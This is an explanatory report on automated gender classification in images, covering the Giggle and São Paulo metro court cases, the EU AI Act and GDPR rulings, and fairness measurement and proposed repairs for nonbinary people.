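Cooper Hewitt's guidelines start from the principle that people who can see something should share it with those who cannot. The "and/or" in their gender rule makes it looser than Chicago's, because a curator can write "woman" based on how someone looks. A careful person can therefore make the same guess as a classifier. Hanley and colleagues note that many of the concerns Bennett's participants raised applied equally to human-written descriptions.

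The museums do have advantages over Facebook. The Chicago museum's collection held about 2,500 works, while Facebook users uploaded 350 million pictures a day. A curator can look up an artist's notes, ask the person in a portrait or decide that gender matters to one work and not to another. Facebook had to apply one list of words to everything. As a result, its system described the photograph of President Kennedy in his car shortly before his assassination as "Ten people, car". Chancey Fleet, an accessibility advocate, called the feature "famously useless in the blind community".

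Facebook was also cautious for the sake of blind users, who cannot check a tag against the picture and might make an embarrassing comment to a friend because of a wrong one. The company required about 80% confidence for ordinary tags and as much as 98% for a few sensitive ones. It tried reporting the confidence with each tag, but users found the figures cumbersome and hard to interpret, so it began every description with "Image may contain" instead.

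Describing only what is visible also has problems. Sighted people use many subtle clues, but the software mentions only a few obvious ones. Hanley and colleagues give the example of alt text that reads "person" and "red nail polish". With nothing else to go on, the listener may take the nail polish as proof that the person is a woman, making the guess that the software avoided. More detail would help, since "long hair" suggests something different next to "guitar".

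An accurate detail does not always belong in a caption. A wheelchair is plainly visible, and software can probably recognise it reliably, but mentioning it in every caption may draw attention to a disability that has nothing to do with the scene. Gender may likewise be unnecessary in a caption for a holiday snapshot, but a caption for a photograph of the first woman to hold some office makes little sense without it.

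Hanley and colleagues consider naming people as an alternative. Facebook let users opt in to facial recognition so that alt text could name them to blind friends. The software could also repeat the gender a person had entered in their own profile instead of guessing it. This works only for people who are famous or whom the listener knows, and only if they let Facebook recognise their faces. Someone who did not want software to guess their gender would have to choose between the guess and facial recognition, a kind of surveillance they might like even less.

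## Gender labels used on real people, and the law

People rarely learn that an image service has labelled them, so detailed accounts of gender labels in use are scarce. Two disputes, however, went to court and left long public records. In Australia, a women-only app used gender-recognition software to help decide who could join. In São Paulo, a metro operator installed cameras that recorded passengers' apparent gender while they looked at advertisements.

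### A women-only app

Sall Grover founded the Australian app Giggle for Girls to give women a refuge from men's behaviour online. Users could look for flatmates, work and friends, and the app had a dating section for lesbians. In *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024), the first of the main rulings in the dispute, Justice Robert Bromwich of the Federal Court of Australia described how the app controlled entry.

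Soon after a trial version appeared in February 2020, Giggle received more than 5,000 applications from people Grover judged from their photographs to be male. Grover said that several men got in. Giggle then began using a gender classifier sold by Kairos. A new user entered a phone number and took a selfie, and anyone the software classified as female could use the app straight away. Anyone else saw "oops you have not been verified please try again".

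Grover testified that the software detected gender with 94% accuracy and that she had chosen this level. She wanted to keep out most men without excluding many women because of poor photographs. She probably set a confidence threshold, since customers of an image service can often choose one but can't normally choose its accuracy.

Staff also looked at new users' selfies to catch men the software had let through. Grover shared this work with her mother and a friend, but the judge thought she had done nearly all of it herself. Between 50 and 5,000 people a day were trying to join. If someone looked male to her, she blocked the account.

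Staff could see everyone the software had admitted, so they could reverse a "female" label they thought was wrong. But they were not notified when it rejected someone, so a woman labelled male had to complain before anyone would look at her picture.

Grover's evidence about complaints was not entirely consistent. In her affidavit, she said she looked at the photographs of people who emailed, let in those who looked female and asked for another picture in doubtful cases. In cross-examination, she said one of the app's email addresses received mostly abuse from men, sometimes thousands of messages, which staff routinely deleted or left unread.

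Some of the women the software rejected may well have had dark skin, judging by Raji and Buolamwini's 2018 test of Kairos's classifier, although Giggle may have used a later version.

### Roxanne Tickle's account

Roxanne Tickle is a trans woman whose Queensland birth certificate has recorded her as female since she had surgery. She joined Giggle in February 2021. The app told her that Kairos's software and a member of staff would assess her selfie, and the software let her in. Over the next few months she read posts but wrote none, and lost interest because there were few users to connect with.

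In September or early October 2021, Tickle found that she could no longer post or comment. When she tried to buy premium features, she saw the words "User Blocked". She emailed Grover, who apologised and promised to look into the problem personally. After Tickle phoned and sent a text message, Grover looked up her selfie, "saw a male person" and blocked her number. Tickle also sent several polite follow-up emails, but nobody replied.

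Grover could not remember initially removing Tickle from the app, but agreed that she would have done so after looking at the selfie and deciding that Tickle was not a woman. The judge thought that Grover had probably been working through a backlog of photographs and reached Tickle's seven months late. Tickle's profile did not mention that she was trans.

The classifier and the app's owner had reached opposite conclusions from the same photograph. Tickle would say the software was right. Grover, who believes that only a person's sex at birth can make them a woman, would say it was wrong. The four services in the 2019 Instagram test also labelled most trans women female, though the test did not include Kairos. A classifier that responds to how a face looks is a poor tool for enforcing a rule about sex at birth, and Grover's own check had the same weakness because she was also looking at faces.

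### The rulings

Tickle complained to the Australian Human Rights Commission in December 2021 and sued after Grover declined to take part in conciliation. Giggle closed the app in August 2022.

Australia's Sex Discrimination Act prohibits businesses from discriminating on the basis of gender identity when they provide services. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their gender identity or a characteristic associated with it. Indirect discrimination means imposing a condition that puts people of a particular gender identity at a disadvantage.

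In August 2024, Justice Bromwich ruled that Giggle and Grover had discriminated indirectly by requiring users to look like cisgender women, which put trans women at a disadvantage. He rejected the claim of direct discrimination because the evidence did not show that Grover had known Tickle was trans. He awarded Tickle A$10,000 but refused to order an apology because he thought it would inevitably be insincere.

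Both sides appealed. In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia found that removing Tickle and later refusing to let her back in were both direct discrimination. They raised the award to A$20,000.

The main disagreement with the first ruling was over whether a business must know that someone is trans to discriminate directly against them. The Act defines gender identity to include gender-related appearance as well as a person's sense of self. Justice Perry, who wrote the reasons on this point, concluded that acting on someone's appearance can be direct discrimination even without that knowledge. Otherwise, she reasoned, anyone could escape the law by denying that they knew, or by denying that trans women exist as a group distinct from men.

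Grover and Giggle argued that they had excluded everyone who looked male and would have treated a cisgender man the same way. Justice Perry instead compared Tickle with a cisgender woman, because Tickle had applied in good faith as a woman. This choice largely settled the case, since a cisgender man would also have been excluded, but a cisgender woman would have kept her account. Readers who believe that trans women are men will think that the court made the wrong comparison. The judges stressed that they had to apply the Act and had no power to rule on whether it was desirable.

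On 10 September 2026, the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal from Grover. The Act permits special measures to achieve equality between men and women, and Grover had argued that Giggle was one. The lower courts had held that such a measure could still discriminate unlawfully by gender identity. The High Court saw "no reason to doubt" that interpretation, as Watson (2026) reported in *High Court rejects Sall Grover appeal in long-running gender case*. A legal blogger who had criticised the appeal ruling called the refusal disappointing in Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026).

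### What the rulings mean for software

None of these courts held that Giggle broke the law by using a gender classifier. The software had admitted Tickle, so she had no complaint about its label. Justice Bromwich accepted that she had passed the check, but he treated it as her own conclusion that the software had recognised her as a woman.

The reasoning in the appeal could still apply to a classifier. If a business discriminates directly when an employee rejects a trans woman for looking male, it should arguably also be liable when its software does the same. That would also fit the theory of conferral, on which the company gives or withholds the status and the software is only its tool.

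A business that welcomed trans women but used a classifier that rejected some of them would present a harder case. Justice Perry relied partly on evidence that Giggle had a policy of excluding trans women. Without such a policy, a court might find only indirect discrimination, and the business could try to prove that its photograph check was reasonable. Grover's lawyers tried to raise that defence on appeal, but the judges ruled that it was too late. Grover also did not rely on the Act's general exemptions, which include one for services that a business can provide only to members of one sex.

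Tickle could object because she knew that someone had blocked her and knew whom to write to. Even so, the High Court's decision came almost five years after her removal, when the app had been offline for four years.

### The São Paulo metro doors

ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed what it called digital interactive doors in seven stations. The doors had screens that showed advertisements and cameras that faced the passengers. The American company AdMobilize developed the software, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*.

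Idec, a Brazilian consumer organisation, sued ViaQuatro in 2018. The court ordered the company to switch off the cameras within 48 hours and later told it to cover them with stickers. ViaQuatro argued that the system detected faces without recognising anyone. The company said the system counted people and recorded their gender, age group and emotions, and how long they stayed and looked. It also said it kept no images and produced only statistics.

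In May 2021, Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição of a São Paulo civil court ruled mostly in Idec's favour (São Paulo Court of Appeals, 2021). ViaQuatro had to prove that the system was as harmless as it claimed, but instead of asking for an expert examination of the doors, it offered an expert report from another lawsuit. The judge refused to admit the report because Idec had taken no part in producing it, and noted that the expert had tested identical equipment, not the doors themselves.

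The judge added that ViaQuatro would have lost even if the system did not identify anyone, because the company had used passengers' faces for commercial purposes without telling them or asking for their consent. In her view, merely detecting a face came close to processing biometric data, which Brazilian law treats as sensitive. She distinguished the doors from security cameras, which protect the passengers they film.

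She barred the company from collecting passengers' images or other personal data through the doors without their prior consent and ordered it to pay R$100,000 into a public fund. Idec had asked for at least R$100 million, which she considered far too much, partly because nobody had shown that the company had shared the images or stored them permanently. Idec (2023) reported that an appeal court raised the sum to R$500,000 in May 2023 and that ViaQuatro could still appeal again.

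Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, warned the court in an expert opinion that automatic gender recognition systematically harms trans and nonbinary people, according to its *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020). The judge did not discuss that argument. She based her decision on consent, information and the right to control one's own image, so her ruling against ViaQuatro did not depend on whether the gender labels were correct.

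That made the case easier to win, because nobody had to find a passenger whom the software had misgendered or prove that an unseen label had hurt anyone. The ruling protected all passengers, including nonbinary ones. But it left ViaQuatro free to start again with passengers' consent, and the software could still have given a consenting nonbinary passenger one of two wrong labels.

Giggle used gender labels to admit or reject individuals, so a wrong label could exclude a woman from the app. ViaQuatro used them to describe an audience, and a passenger's label did not affect their travel. Tickle had a personal claim to compensation, while Idec sued on behalf of the public, and the payment in its case went to a fund rather than to passengers.

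### Why the EU's ban leaves out gender

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories on the basis of biometric data such as facial images. The Act's recitals (introductory notes) list sex among the possible categories, along with age, hair colour and tattoos, so a gender classifier that labels passers-by "male" or "female" seems to fall within the definition. The definition excludes a feature that is a minor but technically necessary part of another commercial service, such as a filter that lets shoppers see a product on their own faces.

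Article 5 bans the sale or use of systems that categorise individuals from biometric data to infer their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their political, religious or philosophical views, or whether they belong to a trade union. The ban does not mention gender or gender identity, so software may still guess a person's gender from their face.

The list in Article 5 of the AI Act probably omits gender because it closely follows the special categories of data that get extra protection under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Those categories have never included gender. Organisations routinely record people's gender, and a ban would have affected many ordinary visitor counters in shops and advertising screens as well as gates like Giggle's.

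EU lawmakers considered a broader ban. In 2021, the EU's data protection authorities recommended prohibiting software that uses biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other grounds of discrimination. The European Parliament's 2023 version of the bill would have banned biometric categorisation by any sensitive or protected characteristic, and its notes listed gender and gender identity among them. The Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on the shorter list in negotiations.

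Two other parts of the Act matter for gender labels. Article 50 requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it. The Act also sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, checks on the quality of training data and human oversight. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed these duties for the category that includes biometrics.

| Rule in the AI Act | Does it cover gender labels? | In force from |
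|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring race, beliefs, sexual orientation and similar traits | No | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that software is categorising them | Yes, in most uses | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Unclear | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

The third row is uncertain because the Act's list of high-risk uses and the matching recital describe high-risk categorisation differently. The list refers to "sensitive or protected attributes", and sex is a protected characteristic in EU discrimination law. The recital refers only to the GDPR's special categories, which do not include gender. A company that sells a gender classifier can therefore argue that the strict duties do not apply to it, and its critics can argue that they do.

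If ViaQuatro installed its doors in Paris today, it would have to tell passengers about them. It could not use them to infer passengers' race, but the Act would not stop it from recording their gender. A notice would address the secrecy that the São Paulo judge condemned, but it would give passengers little choice, since people who need a train can't easily avoid the platform.

The São Paulo judge's treatment of faces as sensitive data would not apply directly in Europe either. The GDPR gives biometric data special protection only when someone uses it to identify a particular person. In 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, discussed a shop that adapts its advertisements to customers' gender and age, as detected by camera. It concluded that the special protection would not apply if the system only classified people. The shop would still need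 a lawful reason to process the pictures under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

### The campaign for a ban

In 2021, as the EU began debating the AI Act, Access Now and the LGBT+ organisation All Out called on it to ban software that predicts gender or sexual orientation. They got roughly half of what they asked for. After the São Paulo ruling that year, Verónica Arroyo of Access Now urged governments to "ban automated gender recognition in public spaces".

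The argument for a ban is strongest in the case of nonbinary people, because accuracy rules cannot help them. A ban would also spare regulators from judging each use separately, and it would not depend on anyone discovering what a hidden camera had recorded.

A total ban would also stop uses that few people object to, such as trans people testing their own photographs and the measurement of discrimination, which Dong and Wang would allow. Arroyo's narrower demand, limited to public spaces, would still allow many of these uses. It would cover the advertising screens on metro doors but might not cover Giggle, whose users took their selfies at home. That is a problem for the campaign, because Giggle's selfie check could affect a person far more than an advertising screen could.

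### Gender in company records

Two rulings in 2025 made the GDPR more useful to people who object to gender data. Both bear on what a company may do with a gender label it has attached to a known customer, though neither concerned image recognition.

In *Mousse*, decided in January, the EU Court of Justice considered an anti-discrimination association's complaint about a French railway company's website, which made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" to buy a ticket. The company wanted the titles to address customers personally. The court ruled that the company did not need them to sell tickets, because it could greet everyone with a neutral phrase. It added that a company cannot rely on its commercial interests to justify collecting titles if it has not told customers what those interests are, or if customers' rights outweigh them, for example because of a risk of discrimination by gender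 identity.

The same test should also be a problem for a company that infers the title from a photograph, since a railway that does not need to ask whether a customer is a man or a woman presumably does not need to guess. The ruling would help less against an anonymous count of men and women, because the GDPR stops applying once nobody can connect the data to a person. The ruling also leaves room for services that depend on gender.

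*Deldits*, decided in March, concerned an Iranian refugee in Hungary, a trans man whom the asylum register recorded as female. The authorities refused to correct the entry because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery. The court held that the GDPR's right to have inaccurate data corrected covers gender identity. A state may ask for reasonable evidence, but it may not require surgery or refuse a correction because its own law has no procedure for recognising a change of gender.

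The court also held that the accuracy of data depends on why someone collected it, so the purpose matters for a label such as "Male", which can have several meanings. Suppose a shop's camera labels a trans woman "Male" and the shop stores the word in her loyalty account. If the shop uses the entry to decide how to address her, she has a good case that it is inaccurate. The shop might reply that the entry records only how she looked on one day, but that defence would be hard to sustain if the shop then sent her letters addressed to "Mr".

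*Deldits* does not settle what a nonbinary customer can demand. The refugee in that case wanted to switch from one existing entry to the other, whereas a nonbinary customer may need the company to add an entry or leave the field blank. *Mousse* may help more, because someone who can show that a company does not need the data can ask the company to delete it.

### Laws that recognise only two sexes

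These rulings strengthened claims based on gender identity, but several governments adopted rules that recognize only male and female. In January 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to treat sex as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female". The order defines the sexes by the reproductive cells they produce and bars agencies from treating gender identity as a substitute for sex. Hungary amended its constitution in April 2025 to state that a person is either male or female. Slovakia's parliament passed a similar amendment that September.

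Courts have also disagreed about what "sex" means in existing laws. The UK Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that "woman" and "sex" in Britain's Equality Act refer to biological sex, even for a trans woman whose legal gender is female. A British version of Giggle might therefore lawfully exclude Tickle, if it met the Act's conditions for single-sex services. In Tickle's case, Justice Bromwich treated sex as something that can change in law, and the appeal judges found they did not need to decide whether it can.

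These laws remove one official reason for a vendor to offer a third label, because a US agency that must record everyone as male or female has no obvious use for a "nonbinary" field. The laws also weaken the legal position of people who object to having only two options, at least in dealings with those governments. But EU privacy law still binds Hungary and Slovakia, and *Deldits* shows that a national definition of sex does not necessarily block a request to correct a record.

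The laws do not make gender classifiers more accurate. The services in the 2019 test labelled most trans men male and most trans women female, and under the American definition those labels would be errors. An agency that used such software to check people's sex would therefore get wrong answers about most trans people, and would also wrongly challenge some cisgender women.

None of these measures requires anyone to use a gender classifier. The risk is that rules about who may enter a space create demand for quick checks, and a vendor's "Female" label looks like one. Giggle's owner used software for this purpose, but it admitted a person she wanted to keep out, and she ended up checking the photographs by eye.

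### How often this happens

Neither case shows how common such uses are. Both became public because someone with the means to sue found out what had happened. Tickle saw the words "User Blocked", and Idec had lawyers and an interest in consumer data. Nobody has a similar reason to sue a shop that quietly counts its visitors by gender, or an advertiser that buys the totals.

Cases that reach court also tend to be unusual. Tickle's case became a test of what Australian law means by gender identity, which explains why the parties spent years on it. A woman who failed the selfie check because of bad lighting would more likely have used another app than sued. The case does not show that software usually admits trans women and people exclude them.

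To estimate how often gender labels harm people, researchers would need to know how many organisations use the labels, how many people those organisations label and what happens to those people afterwards. Vendors know which customers use their gender features but rarely publish that information. The organisations that use the labels may not know much more. Giggle, for example, had roughly 20,000 users by September 2021, but the app did not notify its staff when the software turned someone away.

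## Fairness measurement and proposed repairs

A vendor can check a classifier for wrong labels before selling it. The usual fairness test compares its accuracy across groups, as *Gender Shades* did for gender and skin type. A two-label classifier can pass this test while mislabelling every nonbinary person.

### A perfect fairness score

Suppose a classifier labels 495 men, 495 women and 10 nonbinary people. It is right about 98% of the men and 98% of the women, but wrong about all the nonbinary people because it has no correct label for them. Its overall accuracy is

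$$\frac{(990 \times 0.98) + (10 \times 0)}{1000} = 0.9702$$

or about 97.0%. The gap between men and women is zero, so a tester who compared only those two groups would find no bias. If the vendor then eliminated every error for men and women, overall accuracy would reach 99.0%, with nonbinary people still at 0%.

The problem may not appear in the results at all, depending on how the testers handle the 10 nonbinary people.

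| What the testers do with the 10 people | Overall accuracy | Gap between men and women | Accuracy for nonbinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask their gender and report them as a group | 97.0% | 0 | 0% |
| Leave them out | 98.0% | 0 | Not reported |
| Have annotators sort them into men and women by sight | About 98% | About 0 | Not reported |

In the last row, the classifier would probably agree with the annotators about these 10 people roughly as often as about anyone else. Most gender-labelled image databases use only the labels "male" and "female", so tests based on them resemble the second or third row.

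Better formulas would not help if testers leave a group out. In *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*, Wu, Protopapas and colleagues (2020) divide the lowest group accuracy by the highest and treat a result below 80% as a sign of discrimination, a threshold they adapted from a rule of thumb in American employment law. If the groups are men and women, the classifier above scores 98 ÷ 98, or 100%, but adding nonbinary people as a third group lowers its score to 0 ÷ 98, or 0%.

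Katzman and colleagues found five kinds of fairness test in research on image tagging. Researchers compare accuracy, look for harmful or missing tags, compare how often each group receives a tag, alter a picture to see whether the tags change, and examine what a model computes internally. Katzman and colleagues argue that no single kind is definitive. Altering a picture can show what a classifier relies on, even if the tester does not know the person's gender. If a volunteer puts on a long wig and the label changes from "Male" to "Female", the classifier relies on hair.

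Even tests that include nonbinary people may include too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a test included 10 nonbinary people and a classifier with a third label were right about 5 of them, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on nonbinary people would run from about 19% to 81%.

### The auditor's dilemma

To report results for nonbinary people, an auditor has to know which people in the test data are nonbinary. Having annotators or software guess would repeat the classification that the audit is meant to examine. Asking people is more accurate, but it creates a record of their gender that could harm them if it leaked.

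An auditor can tell from the list of labels alone, without this information, that a two-label classifier is always wrong about nonbinary people. The dilemma arises with questions that the list cannot answer, such as whether a search engine ranks nonbinary musicians lower than others, or whether a face-matching system fails more often for nonbinary people.

*Much Ado About Gender*, a 2023 review by Christine Pinney and colleagues, covers 598 papers on search engines and recommender systems, published between 2017 and 2021, that mentioned gender or a related term. Of the 73 that used gender as a variable, 62 recognised only men and women, without comment. The other 11 added a category such as "unisex" or acknowledged that two categories were too few. None of the 73 had a category that affirmed nonbinary identities. One person coded all the papers, but counting a paper's gender categories leaves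 little room for interpretation.

Most of the 73 papers used self-reported gender, or public datasets that appeared to contain it. Annotators supplied the gender labels in 16 papers, and researchers inferred them from names, voices, pictures or similar clues in seven. Pinney and colleagues point out that self-reported data can still misgender people, because a form with only two boxes forces nonbinary people to choose a wrong one or leave the question blank.

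Twenty of the papers audited how a system behaves. Pinney and colleagues consider this one of the better uses of gender data, since auditors usually publish totals instead of individual labels. Researchers at Spotify, for example, needed the artists' gender to find that the service's recommendations included a slightly higher share of female artists than listeners chose for themselves. But an audit limited to two genders can reinforce discrimination against nonbinary people. If the auditors infer gender, they may also confirm only that the system works for people who look or behave as others expect of their gender. Three of the audits used inferred gender.

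Pinney and colleagues advise against using gender to personalise results, which 21 of the papers did. They describe a system that the Chinese technology company Baidu built for KFC restaurants in Beijing, which estimated customers' gender, age and "beauty" from their faces to suggest a meal. According to Baidu, a man in his early twenties might see a crispy chicken burger with wings and a cola, and a woman in her fifties might see porridge and soy milk. Systems like this can also generate sales that seem to confirm their own assumptions. If the screen keeps offering porridge to older women, for example, some will buy it.

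For researchers who do need gender data, Pinney and colleagues recommend recruiting nonbinary people deliberately, documenting where each label came from, and choosing statistical methods that can handle more than two groups even if the current data has only two. Combining small groups simplifies the calculations but can hide problems. One dataset of Wikipedia biographies reduced more than 20 gender identities to "male", "female", a third category and "unknown", counting trans men as men and trans women as women. With this grouping, Scheuerman and colleagues could not have reported from their Instagram test that the services mislabelled trans men far more often than other men.

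### Asking volunteers

A research group at Sony tried to avoid the dilemma by paying volunteers for photographs and asking them to describe themselves. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) present the resulting dataset, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. They argue that auditors previously had only poor options: public datasets with legal or ethical problems, small collections gathered with consent, private data that outsiders could not inspect, datasets still circulating after their creators had withdrawn them, or no audit at all.

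FHIBE contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Every participant signed a consent form and can withdraw at any time without returning the payment. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because people often share their pronouns publicly, while revealing a gender identity can put some of them at risk. Participants could choose "she", "he", "they", "ze", none of these, or "prefer not to say", and select more than one pronoun.

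Xiang and colleagues tested two general models. One was OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. They gave it 16 captions, four each for "she", "he", "they" and a person of unspecified gender, and recorded which scored highest for each picture. An unspecified caption, such as "a photo of a person", scored highest for 69% of pictures of people who use "he" and 38% of pictures of people who use "she". The researchers interpret this as a sign that CLIP treats men as the default kind of person. Many of its gender errors involved people whose hair did not fit the stereotype, such as long-haired people who use "he".

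The other model, BLIP-2, answers questions about pictures. It used the wrong pronoun about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". When the researchers asked why someone was likeable, its answers included "because she is a woman", although the question did not mention gender. Both models are several years old, so these results are better evidence of what the dataset can be used to find than of how current models behave.

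FHIBE provides much less information about people who use neither "she" nor "he". The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) has tables of results by pronoun for eight standard tasks, such as finding faces, but their only pronoun columns are "She" and "He". Several of these tables cover all 10,941 appearances of a person in the pictures, with 5,037 under "She" and 5,825 under "He". That leaves 79, or a few more if some people chose both pronouns. At five or six appearances each, these are probably only about 15 people, some of whom may have declined to answer. The researchers offered more than two options but recruited too few people who chose the others to measure how well software works for them.

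Their captions for CLIP also reintroduced the assumption that gender is visible. One of the four for "they" was "A photo of a person with non-binary visual features", although the supplement argues that pronouns, gender and sex cannot be reliably judged from appearance. FHIBE also groups nonbinary people who use "she" with women who do, so an auditor can use the dataset to check whether a caption has the right pronoun, but not whether a label of "Female" matches someone's gender identity.

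Sony's team paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, of which it kept 10,318, and spent roughly $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform, not counting the researchers' time. The Instagram test used 350 pictures per hashtag. If 1% of volunteers are nonbinary, a team would need about 35,000 volunteers to include 350 nonbinary people, nearly 18 times as many as Sony had. Recruiting nonbinary people directly would cost less, but it would create a collection of their faces, which worries critics of such audits.

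Xiang and colleagues suspect that higher pay for hard-to-recruit groups, such as older people, encouraged some people to submit strangers' photographs. They removed 3,848 suspicious images. A reviewer might notice that a face does not match a stated age, but nobody can check pronouns that way. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the project accepts the pronouns people report.

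Sony lets users test models with FHIBE but not train them on it, except for models that detect or reduce bias. This limits the risk that somebody will use the pictures to train a gender classifier. Sony also forbids users to identify the people in the pictures, but Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that it cannot guarantee anonymity.

Self-reported data improves a test of a classifier, but it does not change what the classifier returns. Proposals to repair the classifier itself usually start by changing its list of labels.

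### Adding a third label

Wu and colleagues built a classifier that could return "non-binary". They began with a two-label model trained on *Adience*, a collection of photographs from Flickr. The model correctly labelled 94.4% of the *Adience* test pictures but 51.7% of a new set of 1,260 pictures, 510 of which showed nonbinary people.

To train a model with a third label, researchers collected about 2,000 pictures of 67 public figures on Wikipedia's list of people with nonbinary gender identities, along with pictures of men and women of several races. The table compares the two-label model with the best three-label version, which combined the predictions of three neural networks.

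| People in the test pictures | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| Women | 85.8% | 88.7% |
| Nonbinary people | 0% | 92.0% |
| Everyone | 51.7% | 90.4% |

By these figures, the repair worked very well. Accuracy for the worst-served group was now 96% of accuracy for the best-served group, far above the 80% threshold. Wu and colleagues concluded that they had removed the unequal impact on nonbinary people.

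The 92% probably overstates what the model learned about nonbinary people. There were about 30 pictures of each of the 67 people, and the paper does not describe any step to prevent pictures of the same person from appearing in both the training and test sets. A network could therefore have scored well by learning to recognise 67 faces. The three people shown as examples in the paper are also drag performers, whose stage makeup is not typical of nonbinary people. Wu and colleagues found signs of overfitting in the networks they combined, which scored about 10 percentage points higher on training pictures than on others.

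Even with an excellent test, the proportion of nonbinary people in it would matter. They made up 40% of the test pictures, but would be a small minority in almost any crowd. Suppose that 1% of the people passing a camera are nonbinary, and that some visual cue, such as an unusual mixture of masculine and feminine styles, occurs in 40% of them and 4% of everyone else. The share of people with the cue who are nonbinary is

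$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.40}{(0.01 \times 0.40) + (0.99 \times 0.04)} = \frac{0.0040}{0.0436} \approx 0.09$$

In a crowd of 10,000, the cue would flag 40 of the 100 nonbinary people and 396 of the other 9,900, so only about 9% of those flagged would be nonbinary. The cue is ten times as common among nonbinary people as among others, but the others outnumber them 99 to 1. If 40% of the crowd were nonbinary, as in the test by Wu and colleagues, about 87% of those flagged would be nonbinary.

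For a "nonbinary" label to be right even half the time in an ordinary crowd, the cue behind it could occur in only about 0.4% of men and women. A stricter cut-off could wrongly label fewer men and women as nonbinary, but it would also miss more nonbinary people.

The 396 false alarms would include women with shaved heads and men with long hair and earrings, who may already be tired of questions about their gender. A correct label can also do harm, for example if a camera at reception reveals that an employee is nonbinary when they have not told anyone at work.

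Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish between identities such as agender and genderfluid, and that some people reject gender labels altogether. They propose replacing the categories with a scale from feminine to masculine, which would avoid a sharp boundary but still estimate gender from the face.

### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti want users to be able to override the gender a program assigns them. In their design, Fairness through Feedback, the program guesses the user's gender from a picture of their face and displays the guess. The user leaves the answer box blank if the guess is right, or types "man", "woman" or "non-binary" to replace it. If the user does not answer within five seconds, the program keeps its guess.

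The program also keeps its guess if the user types something not on the list, so someone who enters "agender" gets the machine's label. Quaresmini and Zanotti say, however, that developers could easily extend the list.

The five-second limit creates a similar problem. A person who reads slowly, uses a screen reader or has put the phone down is assigned the machine's guess, and the program returns the same value as if the person had confirmed it. Anyone who later examined the database could mistake a missing answer for confirmation. Storing "no answer" instead would take almost no extra work.

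For users who respond in time, the design corrects errors that a more accurate classifier would still make. But with a classifier that is 98% accurate for men and women, they would have to correct it about once in 50 uses on average, while a nonbinary user would have to correct it every time. Quaresmini and Zanotti acknowledge that it may be unjust to place this burden on marginalised people. They have built a preliminary prototype but report no trial with users.

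They also consider why an app should not simply ask users their gender. They accept that their design is slower and less automatic than an ordinary classifier, but describe the disagreement as a conflict between fairness and efficiency, and put fairness first. They add that users could agree to share their pictures and corrections to help researchers build more inclusive datasets.

This is a good answer to someone who wants a fully automatic classifier, but not to someone who would rather ask people their gender. Quaresmini and Zanotti calculate that their program takes as long as the classification plus the user's response. A plain question would take only the response time, and it would not show anyone a wrong guess. The guess saves most people from typing, but so would a form with a few buttons and an option to skip.

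The shared pictures could also bring back the problem of false alarms. The program starts out unable to recognise nonbinary people, because its training data has only two categories. Quaresmini and Zanotti would check periodically, perhaps once a year, whether corrections had made it accurate enough to update. After the update, it would start guessing from people's faces that they were nonbinary, with false alarms because the group is small. Such guessing is hard to reconcile with their argument that nobody can infer gender from observable features.

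They propose that the usefulness of a classifier, *U*, changes over time *t* in proportion to its accuracy, *A*, divided by the incompleteness of its list of labels, *L*:

$$U(t) \propto \frac{A(t)}{L(t)}$$

Under the formula Quaresmini and Zanotti propose, a classifier's usefulness would fall by almost half if its accuracy rose from 90% to 95% while its list of categories became twice as incomplete. The formula reflects a sensible idea, that a more accurate classifier can still become less useful as its categories go out of date. But Quaresmini and Zanotti have not tested it or explained how to measure incompleteness, so it can't yet help anyone decide when to change a product.

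The proposal covers only uses in which the label does not determine who gets a service or an advantage. It would rule out Giggle's selfie check, parking spaces reserved for women, and a machine that sells discounted bus tickets to women on International Women's Day. This restriction also addresses the worry that a man might "correct" his label to "woman" to get the discount, since the machine would not be offering one. The protection in these cases comes from the ban on using the software rather than from the feedback.

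One use they would allow is directing each customer of an online clothes shop to the men's or women's section. A trans woman whom the software mislabelled could correct the label before the page loaded. A menu with both sections would give her the same choice without a photograph.

### Changing what the label describes

A vendor could keep its classifier and state that the output refers to appearance, as Clarifai does with "masculine" and "feminine". This would remove a false claim about the person. Annotators' impressions are a reasonable ground truth for how someone looks, so measured accuracy for the 10 nonbinary people could also rise from 0% to about 98%, even though the software's output for them would not change.

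The higher score would be legitimate only if customers also treated the output as a description of appearance, which is easily confused with gender. Some image collections use labels that describe appearance, such as "feminine" and "masculine" in *FACET* and "predominantly feminine" and "predominantly masculine" in *MIAP*. The supplement to Sony's paper lists these labels in its tables under the heading "Gender".

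A more thorough change would drop the gender label and report particular features, such as long hair, a beard or glasses. "Long hair" can accurately describe a man, a woman or a nonbinary person. Feature labels also partly resolve the auditors' dilemma. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use "she", and traced the difference to hairstyles, which varied more among them. A developer could make the model more accurate when hairstyles change, without collecting more pictures of women or classifying anyone's gender.

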